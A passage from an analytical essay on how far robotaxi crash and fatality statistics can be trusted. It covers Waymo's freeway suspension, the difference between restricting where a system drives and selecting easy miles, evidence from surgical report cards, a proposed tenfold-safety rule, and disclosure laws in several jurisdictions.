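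On 5 November, three driverless Waymos drove into a freeway construction zone in California. The next day another tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic in San Francisco. Kelety reports that California's DMV then called the company's driverless cars "an imminent hazard to public safety" and barred them from the state's freeways until Waymo shows the agency that it has corrected the problem. Waymo suspended its freeway rides in every city.

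Waymo said that the construction-zone encounters caused no collisions or injuries, so they would not have appeared in its crash rate. Its overall record in construction zones was not much help either. In May it said that its cars safely passed through such zones more than 10,000 times a day. At that pace they would have done so about a million times between the July restart and 5 November, and even a hundred failures on freeways would be 0.01% of the total. If most of the zones were on city streets, the total shows very little about how the cars handle construction on freeways.

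Waymo's city record at night has similar limits. Its cars drive on surface streets at all hours, but a dark freeway is a new combination of conditions. A faster car has to detect an obstacle from farther away to stop in time.

### What testing and staged release add

Besides driverless miles, developers can cite simulations, in which they can repeat a rare event thousands of times. Bishop and Povyakalo's example supports this approach, since 300 well-chosen tests offset most of the harmful effect of a shift in the mix of conditions. But the tests must resemble what the system will meet in use, and the testers must know the correct response. In a reactor, the correct response to each simulated incident is normally to shut down. At a construction zone, a car may have to stop, change lanes or follow a worker's hand signals, and a simulation can omit the detail that would cause the car to respond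 incorrectly.

Supervised driving provides real miles in the new condition with less risk. In November 2025, Tesla had a safety monitor in the driver's seat for highway rides in Austin, and the Chinese company WeRide used safety drivers on highways in Abu Dhabi, according to Insurance Journal. Waymo is continuing its freeway tests with people behind the wheel. A supervisor who takes over may prevent a crash, so the crash rate of supervised cars can't be used as the rate for the system alone. The company has to judge, usually with simulation, what would have happened without the takeover. But takeovers are far more common than deaths, so they can reveal a weakness much sooner.

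Staged release limits how many people a weakness can harm while the company is still learning about it. Waymo took 22 months to go from employee trips to public freeway rides, and the service still had to stop twice in its first year. The second stop is more worrying because it came after a pause in which Waymo had worked on the same problem. New software also makes the old record weaker evidence, since a developer has to assume the update has not made the car worse at something it used to do well.

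Waymo could offer stronger evidence by publishing how many freeway construction zones its cars have encountered and how many they mishandled. If the cars drove through 3,000 typical zones in a row without a mistake, and the software stayed the same, then by the 3 ÷ N rule we could be 95% confident that they fail in fewer than 1 in 1,000. A fleet could collect that evidence long before it had driven enough freeway miles to compare fatality rates.

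## When restriction is safety engineering and when it is selection

A rule that keeps driverless cars off the road in fog can be sound engineering, and it can also make their fatality rate look better than their driving warrants. To judge such a rule, an outsider needs to know who set it, when, and what the operator later claims based on the crash record.

### The engineering case

The premises of the argument for restriction are that a system should run only where its risk is acceptable, that limits on its use remove known hazards, and that experience within those limits justifies widening them.

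The first two premises underlie ISO 21448 (2022), the international standard on the "safety of the intended functionality". It covers hazards that arise even though nothing has broken, such as when a camera works as designed but misses a pedestrian against a low sun. Developers sort driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether they are known, then try to reduce both the known and the unknown hazards. If a known scenario is too risky, the standard allows developers to reduce the risk by improving the system, restricting its use, handing control to a person or guarding against foreseeable misuse.

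Carmakers work this way. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes the methods used to develop and approve BMW's first Level 3 system. The methods were meant to reduce the risks from faults, performance limits and incomplete specifications to an acceptable level.

Engineering alone can't settle what fatality rate is acceptable. The EU's 2022 rules for fully automated vehicles suggest an indicative limit of one death per 10 million hours of operation. That equals 0.5 deaths per 100 million miles for a fleet averaging 20 mph and 0.17 for one averaging 60 mph, so the hourly limit is three times as strict per mile for the faster fleet.

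The second premise holds only if the car or its operator can recognize when a limit applies. Waymo's car in San Antonio detected the floodwater and drove into it anyway. A restriction also does not protect against undiscovered hazards inside the domain.

The third premise is the weakest, because experience in one place may not carry over to another. The *AV Safety and Security Abridged Report* (2023), from the British engineering consultancy HORIBA MIRA, says that tests in Greenwich and Coventry don't justify approving a system for Milton Keynes. It says roads vary too much for "go-anywhere" approvals to be practicable in the foreseeable future. Waymo's vehicles had trouble with construction zones on freeways after years of driving through them in cities, which supports that caution.

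### Graduated licensing

Governments restrict new human drivers for similar reasons. Under graduated licensing, a teenager first drives with a supervisor, then alone with restrictions, such as limits on late-night driving or young passengers, and finally without those restrictions.

Masten, Foss and Marshall studied graduated driver licensing in a 2011 *JAMA* paper, using US fatal crashes from 1986 to 2007. Compared with teenagers of the same age under no graduated licensing programme, 16-year-olds in states that limited both night driving and passengers had 26% fewer fatal crashes per person, but 18-year-olds had 12% more. For ages 16 to 19 together, the difference was not statistically significant.

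Because these rates are per person, they include the benefit of teenagers driving less and the harm of crashes that are only delayed. A rate per mile could miss both. The increase at 18 may mean that restricted drivers gained too little experience, or that some teenagers waited until 18 to avoid the restrictions. The restrictions protected 16-year-olds while they applied, but the study gives little reason to think that the restrictions made them safer drivers afterwards. Likewise, a robotaxi fleet that has never driven in fog will be no better at it when the restriction ends, unless its developer has used the time to improve and test the system.

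Graduated licensing also lacks the features that make people suspicious of robotaxi statistics. Legislators set the limits, and teenagers have no commercial reason to publicize a low crash rate.

### The charge of selection

A critic can accept that restricting the domain is sound safety engineering and still distrust the published fatality rate, because the operator chooses the domain, knows better than anyone where its system performs poorly, and gains if customers, investors and regulators see a low rate.

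All of this is true of robotaxi companies. J3016 lets the developer choose the domain, and only the operator knows how many miles its cars drive on each street at each hour. Matching the human benchmark to the fleet's conditions reduces the problem but can't remove it, because analysts can match only on recorded conditions. Still, these facts show only that a company could choose its miles to improve its statistics. Heart surgery provides the best evidence on whether people select their work this way when others publish their results.

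### Surgical report cards

In December 1990 New York began to publish each hospital's death rate after coronary bypass surgery, and in 1992 it added rates for individual surgeons. Pennsylvania began publishing both in November 1992. Both states adjusted the rates for how ill the patients were, but a surgeon who examines a patient can find that the patient is sicker than the records suggest and decline to operate.

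*Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) tested for this using Medicare records of elderly patients from 1987 to 1994. It compared trends in New York and Pennsylvania with trends in other states, for patients who had bypass surgery and everyone admitted with a heart attack. Surgeons can usually decline to perform a bypass, but hospitals admit heart attack patients as emergencies. If only the bypass group became healthier, selection by surgeons would be a likely reason.

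Bypass patients in the two states became 4% to 5% less ill relative to those elsewhere, as measured by their hospital use in the previous year, while heart attack patients did not. The share of heart attack patients who had a bypass within a year rose by 0.6 to 0.9 percentage points, from about 13%, and the whole increase was among healthier patients. Sicker heart attack patients did worse, and their readmissions for heart failure rose by about 2 percentage points, on a base of 9.4%.

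Under the policy, the one-year death rate among bypass patients fell by about 1 percentage point. There was no such fall among all heart attack patients, and weak evidence suggested a rise of 0.45 points on a base of 33%. Dranove and colleagues concluded that deaths after bypass surgery had fallen because surgeons were operating on healthier people. A robotaxi fleet's crash rate could fall in the same way while the total number of road deaths stayed the same or rose.

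Dranove and colleagues give two reasons for selection besides surgeons' private knowledge. A weak surgeon can look as good as the others by treating healthy patients, on whom all surgeons get similar results. And one or two unlucky deaths can ruin the reputation of a surgeon with few cases a year, so a cautious surgeon may avoid risky patients even if the risk adjustment is right on average. Both reasons could apply to a small robotaxi fleet, for which a single death would dominate the record.

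Surgeons have also admitted to selecting patients. In one survey that Dranove and colleagues cite, 63% of cardiac surgeons said they accepted only healthier bypass candidates because of the report cards. *Public Reporting in Cardiothoracic Surgery* (Leivaditis, Mulita and colleagues, 2026) describes another survey, in which 66% of New York surgeons were less willing to perform a high-risk bypass than an equally risky repair of a torn aorta, for which the state did not publish results.

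### The dispute over report cards

Other researchers think report cards saved lives. New York's risk-adjusted death rate after bypass surgery fell by 41% between 1989 and 1992, from 4.17% to 2.45%. *The impact of Public Reporting on clinical outcomes* (Campanella, Vukovic and colleagues, 2016) pooled ten studies from various fields of medicine and found a 15% lower risk of death with public reporting (95% confidence interval 8% to 21%).

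The studies' results varied widely, and many could not separate better care from healthier patients. In one study in the review, 0.83% of patients died in hospital after angioplasty, a procedure to open blocked arteries, in New York, where publication of results was mandatory, compared with 1.54% in Michigan, where it was not. The difference disappeared once the researchers adjusted for the patients' other illnesses. In Ontario, deaths after bypass surgery fell by 29% when hospitals received their results in confidence, and fell no further when the results became public.

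Kelham, Wragg and Jones (2019), in *Public reporting of PCI operator outcomes*, describe the overall effect of public reporting as mostly positive, but likewise caution about how much the studies vary. Dranove and colleagues report findings for at most the first four years of each state's programme and acknowledge that the long-run benefits could be large. They also found a benefit in those early years, as more of the sicker patients went to teaching hospitals.

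Doctors' selection of patients seems to depend on whether their results are published. Healthcare Economist's *Do surgeons strategically select patients to improve scores* (2012) notes that doctors have less incentive to select patients when their results stay private. The more recent *Association between Public Reporting of Outcomes* reports that patients with cardiogenic shock, in which the heart can't pump enough blood, received mechanical heart support less often in states with public reporting and were more likely to die in hospital. Among those who had also had a heart attack, however, death rates did not differ significantly.

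Some authorities responded by leaving heart attack patients with cardiogenic shock out of the published death rates. Leivaditis and colleagues write that doctors then became less reluctant to treat high-risk patients. A regulator could similarly leave a fleet's first miles in snow out of its headline fatality rate, as long as the company published the data for those miles separately.

### Whether robotaxi operators select their miles

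No published study appears to show whether any ADS operator has restricted its domain in order to lower its published crash rate. A study like Dranove and colleagues' would need records of the trips a company refused and a comparison with similar companies that publish no results. Outsiders have no full record of refused trips, and only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage for crash comparisons.

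Changing Lanes, a newsletter on automated vehicles, says that Waymo has seemed to serve some groups or places worse than others. It does not claim that Waymo did this to improve its crash rate.

Some of Waymo's publicly visible choices would tend to raise its fatality rate, and others would tend to lower it. The company stayed off freeways for years, although people have fewer deaths per mile there, and it concentrated on dense districts with high crash rates. It also runs at night. But its cars seem to spend much of their time on slow streets, and it suspends service in some storms. Passenger demand or engineering caution can explain each choice, so none of them is evidence that Waymo was trying to make its rate look better.

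The harm from selection would also differ from that in surgery. A surgeon who turns a patient away may deny them a treatment that would have helped, but being refused a robotaxi in a storm makes a rider less safe only if the alternative is more dangerous. If a company withdrew from conditions in which its cars were more dangerous than human drivers, the withdrawal could save lives even if the company did it to improve its statistics.

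### Three claims from one record

Companies and commentators use the same record of restricted driving to claim that a system is safe enough where it drives, that it is safer than humans there, or that it is safer than humans in general. The table applies these claims to Waymo and to the invented ADS, which had 0.6 deaths per 100 million easy miles, compared with 0.5 for human drivers on the same kind of miles.

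| Claim | Evidence needed | Invented ADS | Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe enough here | A rate below a stated limit, and safe behaviour at the edge of the domain | Depends on the limit | Few serious crashes, but failures in floods and construction zones |
| Safer than humans here | A matched benchmark | False | Well supported for injuries, not yet for deaths |
| Safer than humans in general | Rates in all the main conditions in which people drive | Can't be tested from its record | Can't be tested from its record |

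Claiming that a system is safe enough here doesn't require comparing it with human drivers. A regulator whose limit was 1.0 could reasonably accept the invented ADS at 0.6, even though human drivers do better on the same roads. Even this claim is hard to prove for deaths. Waymo has been involved in two fatal crashes in 271 million miles, so its true rate of involvement in fatal crashes could be as high as 2.3 per 100 million miles.

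The claim a restricted record can best support is "safer than humans here." A narrow domain makes this claim easier to test because the analyst has fewer conditions to match. The claim applies only to the fleet's own mix of driving, and a result for injuries doesn't establish one for deaths. In their checklist, Scanlon and colleagues also advise against extending findings from one manufacturer to another, so Waymo's results are weak evidence about the safety of Zoox or Tesla.

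A comparison with the national average seems to support the claim that an ADS is "safer than humans in general." The hypothetical ADS beats that average, but it would do worse than people if it drove where they drive. Its developer could not discover this from the fleet's own record.

Commentators can apply safety results from a limited set of roads to the whole country without noticing. Schneier on Security's 2025 post *AI vs. Human Drivers* quotes a neurosurgeon's *New York Times* op-ed that likens driverless cars to a treatment that works so well that researchers end the trial early. The op-ed cites more than 39,000 road deaths a year as a reason to expand their use quickly. But a trial's result applies most directly to patients like those who took part. Waymo's results come from city streets with little snow, while 41% of US road deaths in 2024 were on rural roads. The argument for quick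 expansion is therefore much stronger for similar cities than for the whole country.

The same post quotes a co-author of a forthcoming book who argues that regulators would have halted a drug trial after as many deaths as automated vehicles have caused. This argument is mistaken for a different reason. Drug trial monitors compare deaths among treated patients with deaths in a control group, so a count of deaths alone can't show that a fleet is more dangerous than the drivers it replaces.

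### Checks an outsider can make

An operator should fix its domain, and the conditions by which it will report results, before it collects the data. Otherwise it can improve its record by excluding places or conditions where it was merely unlucky. Suppose a fleet drives in ten equally dangerous districts and has ten crashes in a year. By chance, four districts might have no crashes, three have one, two have two, and one has three. If the company left out the district with three crashes and one of those with two, it would have five crashes in eight districts, and its crash rate would fall by 38% even though neither the driving nor the streets had changed.

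A company must be free to withdraw from a district as soon as it finds a hazard there. But the new limit should apply only to future miles, and earlier crashes in the district should stay in the record. Outsiders could check this if the company kept a dated log of changes to where and when its vehicles may drive.

The human benchmark should cover the same conditions as the fleet's miles. Even then, an average can hide poor driving in one condition.

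That is a reason to publish results by condition as well as overall. *Building Trust Through Transparency* (Fung, Kilander and Shannon, 2026) proposes a US federal reporting standard, with a public dashboard where anyone could compare automated and human-driven vehicles under various conditions, and a more detailed database for researchers. To be useful, the database would need to include miles driven as well as crashes for each condition.

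Companies should also report exits from the domain. They could publish how often their cars stopped and needed help, how often they handed over to a person, and how many trips they refused because of conditions. They could also report crashes in the ten minutes after a handover, instead of only the 30 seconds that NHTSA requires. A sudden increase in safe stops would deserve an explanation, but a high number alone would not be a bad sign, since stopping may be the right response.

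Operators should report results from new driving conditions separately until they have driven enough miles to judge safety there. This keeps a large, safe record from hiding early problems on freeways or in snow. It also removes a reason to avoid such conditions, because driving in them would not raise the headline rate for established areas.

Finally, an estimate of total deaths should appear beside the fleet's rate, since a fleet with a very low rate may prevent few deaths. The estimate should include a range, because nobody has measured what riders do when a robotaxi service declines their trip.

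A fleet that passed all of these checks could still be unsafe, but its operator would find it much harder to lower its published fatality rate by choosing easy miles.

### The problem of small groups

Reporting by condition gives noisy results when the groups are small, as in the IIHS result for Austin, which is based on two Waymo crashes.

Noise can make a safe fleet look dangerous or a dangerous one look safe. Imagine a fleet that drives in 20 small areas and has a tenth of human drivers' serious crash rate in each. Human drivers would average half a serious crash per area over the same distance, so a single crash in any area would make the fleet look twice as dangerous as human drivers there. The fleet has about a 5% chance of at least one crash in a given area, and a 63% chance of at least one across all 20. A regulator who acted on every bad result would probably penalise this fleet.

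If a fleet were twice as dangerous as human drivers in one of those areas, it would have one serious crash there on average, but a 37% chance of none. A regulator who looked only at the count could easily miss the problem.

These numbers are a good reason not to punish a company for one crash in a small area, but results for each area should still be published along with the total. Each result can include a confidence interval, and a regulator can classify it as "better", "worse", or "too little data to tell". Analysts can also use more frequent outcomes such as injuries, combine several years of data, or group similar areas, provided they choose the groups before seeing the results. As a rough minimum, the human benchmark should predict at least three crashes over the distance driven, which is the threshold for a fleet with no crashes.

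Even more frequent outcomes, such as injuries, can mislead, because a fleet could have a low injury rate in a given driving condition and still have too many deaths there.

### The ten-times rule

Families for Safe Streets, an advocacy group of people who lost relatives or were hurt in crashes, wants to make reporting by condition a requirement for deployment. Its framework, *Safety First, Always*, proposes a "Gain & Guard Rule". Before full commercial deployment, a company would have to show a "gain" of at least a tenfold reduction in fatality, injury and crash rates relative to human driving, averaged over its authorised domains and weighted by exposure. The "guard" is that none of these rates may exceed the human rate in any single authorised domain.

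The group argues in Streetsblog's *Driverless Cars Could Save Tens of Thousands of Lives* (2026) that human drivers are a poor standard because their driving already leads to about 40,000 deaths a year, and that commercial aviation is proof that a transport system can do far better. The guard is meant to stop a company from offsetting dangerous driving in one domain with excellent driving in others. The group wants the required gain to rise eventually from tenfold to a hundredfold.

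Andrew Miller, who contributed to the framework, reviews it in Changing Lanes' *Ten Times Safer* (2026). He argues that the tenfold bar is reasonable because Waymo has already reached it, citing 94% fewer serious-injury crashes and 82% fewer injury crashes. But a tenfold reduction is 90%, and an 82% reduction is only about 5.6-fold. The 68% reduction in police-reportable crashes that IIHS found is about threefold. Even for serious-injury crashes, the plausible range for Waymo's reduction starts at about 85%, so its record does not yet prove a tenfold gain, and Waymo would not qualify for full deployment under the rule as written.

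The requirement for deaths is even harder to meet. At the human rate of 2.2 fatal-crash involvements per 100 million miles, a fleet with two fatal crashes would need about 2.9 billion miles to show a tenfold reduction. At 4 million miles a week, Waymo would need about 12 more years without a third fatal crash. A tenfold reduction may also be close to the most that is possible while most other drivers are human. In Waymo's simulations of fatal crashes in Chandler, its software still crashed in 7 of 91 cases, or about 8%.

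The guard has a different weakness. Let wᵢ be the share of the fleet's miles in condition i, aᵢ the fleet's crash rate there and hᵢ the human rate. A fleet that meets the tenfold average has

Σ wᵢaᵢ ≤ 0.1 × Σ wᵢhᵢ

No single term on the left can be larger than the whole right-hand side. The fleet can therefore be worse than people in condition k only if

wₖhₖ < 0.1 × Σ wᵢhᵢ

A fleet that has truly achieved the gain can fail the guard only in conditions that would account for less than a tenth of the crashes human drivers would have over the same miles. Those conditions have the least data.

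| Outcome | Expected of human drivers over Waymo's 271 million miles | One tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Fatal crashes | 6 | 0.6 |
| Serious injury or worse | 57 | 5.7 |
| Any injury | 1,020 | 102 |

With a minimum of three expected crashes, regulators couldn't test the guard on deaths in any of these small conditions, but they could test it on serious injuries in a few and on injuries of any kind in many. Miller reaches a similar conclusion through a different argument. He suggests judging each domain by injuries, crashes, insurance claims and traffic violations, and wants regulators to agree in advance on a shared list of domains and a minimum sample for each. This would make the guard workable, but regulators would no longer test deaths directly.

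The list of domains matters because a company that defined its own could include a dangerous condition in a large, otherwise safe domain. "City streets at all hours" would conceal a problem at dusk that "city streets at dusk" would reveal. Miller reports that the framework has regulators define the domains, which is the right choice because the operator has an interest in how they are drawn.

A more basic objection is that a high bar can lead to more deaths. An ADS five times safer than people would fail the rule, even though it would cut the risk of each human-driven mile it replaced by 80%. Miller cites a 2017 RAND study which found that deploying automated vehicles once they were somewhat better than people would save more lives over thirty years than waiting for near-perfection. To address this, the framework includes a five-stage path from simulation to full deployment, with regulators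 deciding when a company may advance. Its example thresholds for supervised pilots are safety gains of two and four times, so a fleet could save some lives while it improved. The number of lives lost because of the rule would depend on how large those pilots could be.

The number ten is a policy choice, not the result of a risk calculation. The guard has a firmer basis, since few people would accept a fleet that was more dangerous than human drivers in their own neighbourhood just because it was safer elsewhere. Neither half of the rule can be used to judge whether a system is safer than humans in general, because both apply only to authorised domains.

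### What the law requires companies to disclose

Outsiders can apply most of these checks only if companies disclose their domains and their mileage. Laws generally do more about domains.

| Jurisdiction | Operational design domain | Mileage |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | The authorisation specifies locations and circumstances | No general duty to publish it |
| European Union | The manufacturer describes it and the approval authority assesses it | No general duty to publish it |
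| United Nations, Regulation No. 157 | The manufacturer documents it for the approval authority | No general duty to publish it |
| United States, federal | No approval before deployment | Crash reports do not include it |
| California | The DMV describes each company's domain on its website | Passenger services report it to the Public Utilities Commission |

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 comes closest to separating the different claims that people make from a crash record. Its safety principles must aim for vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers, a stricter standard than the average driver. They must also aim to make British roads safer overall than they would have been without automated vehicles, which is a test of total harm. The Act requires the government to monitor and report on how authorised vehicles perform, but leaves much of the detail about data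 to later regulations. In 2025 the government said it planned to have the full scheme in force in the second half of 2027.

In the EU, Implementing Regulation 2022/1426 governs the approval of fully automated vehicles. Manufacturers must describe the domain, show that the system recognises the domain's limits, and report safety-related occurrences to the authorities after approval. UN Regulation No. 157 covers only Level 3 systems that keep a car in its lane on motorway-type roads. A broader UN regulation, drafted in 2024 and 2025, relies on the manufacturer's safety case and on monitoring in service. Under this approach, an authority may know much about a fleet that the public can't check.

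The United States has no federal approval of this kind, because manufacturers certify their own vehicles. NHTSA's 2017 guidance encourages companies to publish safety self-assessments but does not require them to. Its crash-reporting order is mandatory but does not require companies to report mileage. Miller wrote in July 2026 that Congress had still not agreed on how to oversee automated vehicles.

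State rules fill part of the gap. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority's *Conceptual Safety-Focused AV Permitting Framework* says the public can't see even the total autonomous miles each operator drives. That is no longer entirely true in California, where Abdelhalim used reports to the Public Utilities Commission to separate Waymo's empty miles from its passenger miles. But those reports don't include enough information for outsiders to calculate a death rate for dark, wet or fast roads.
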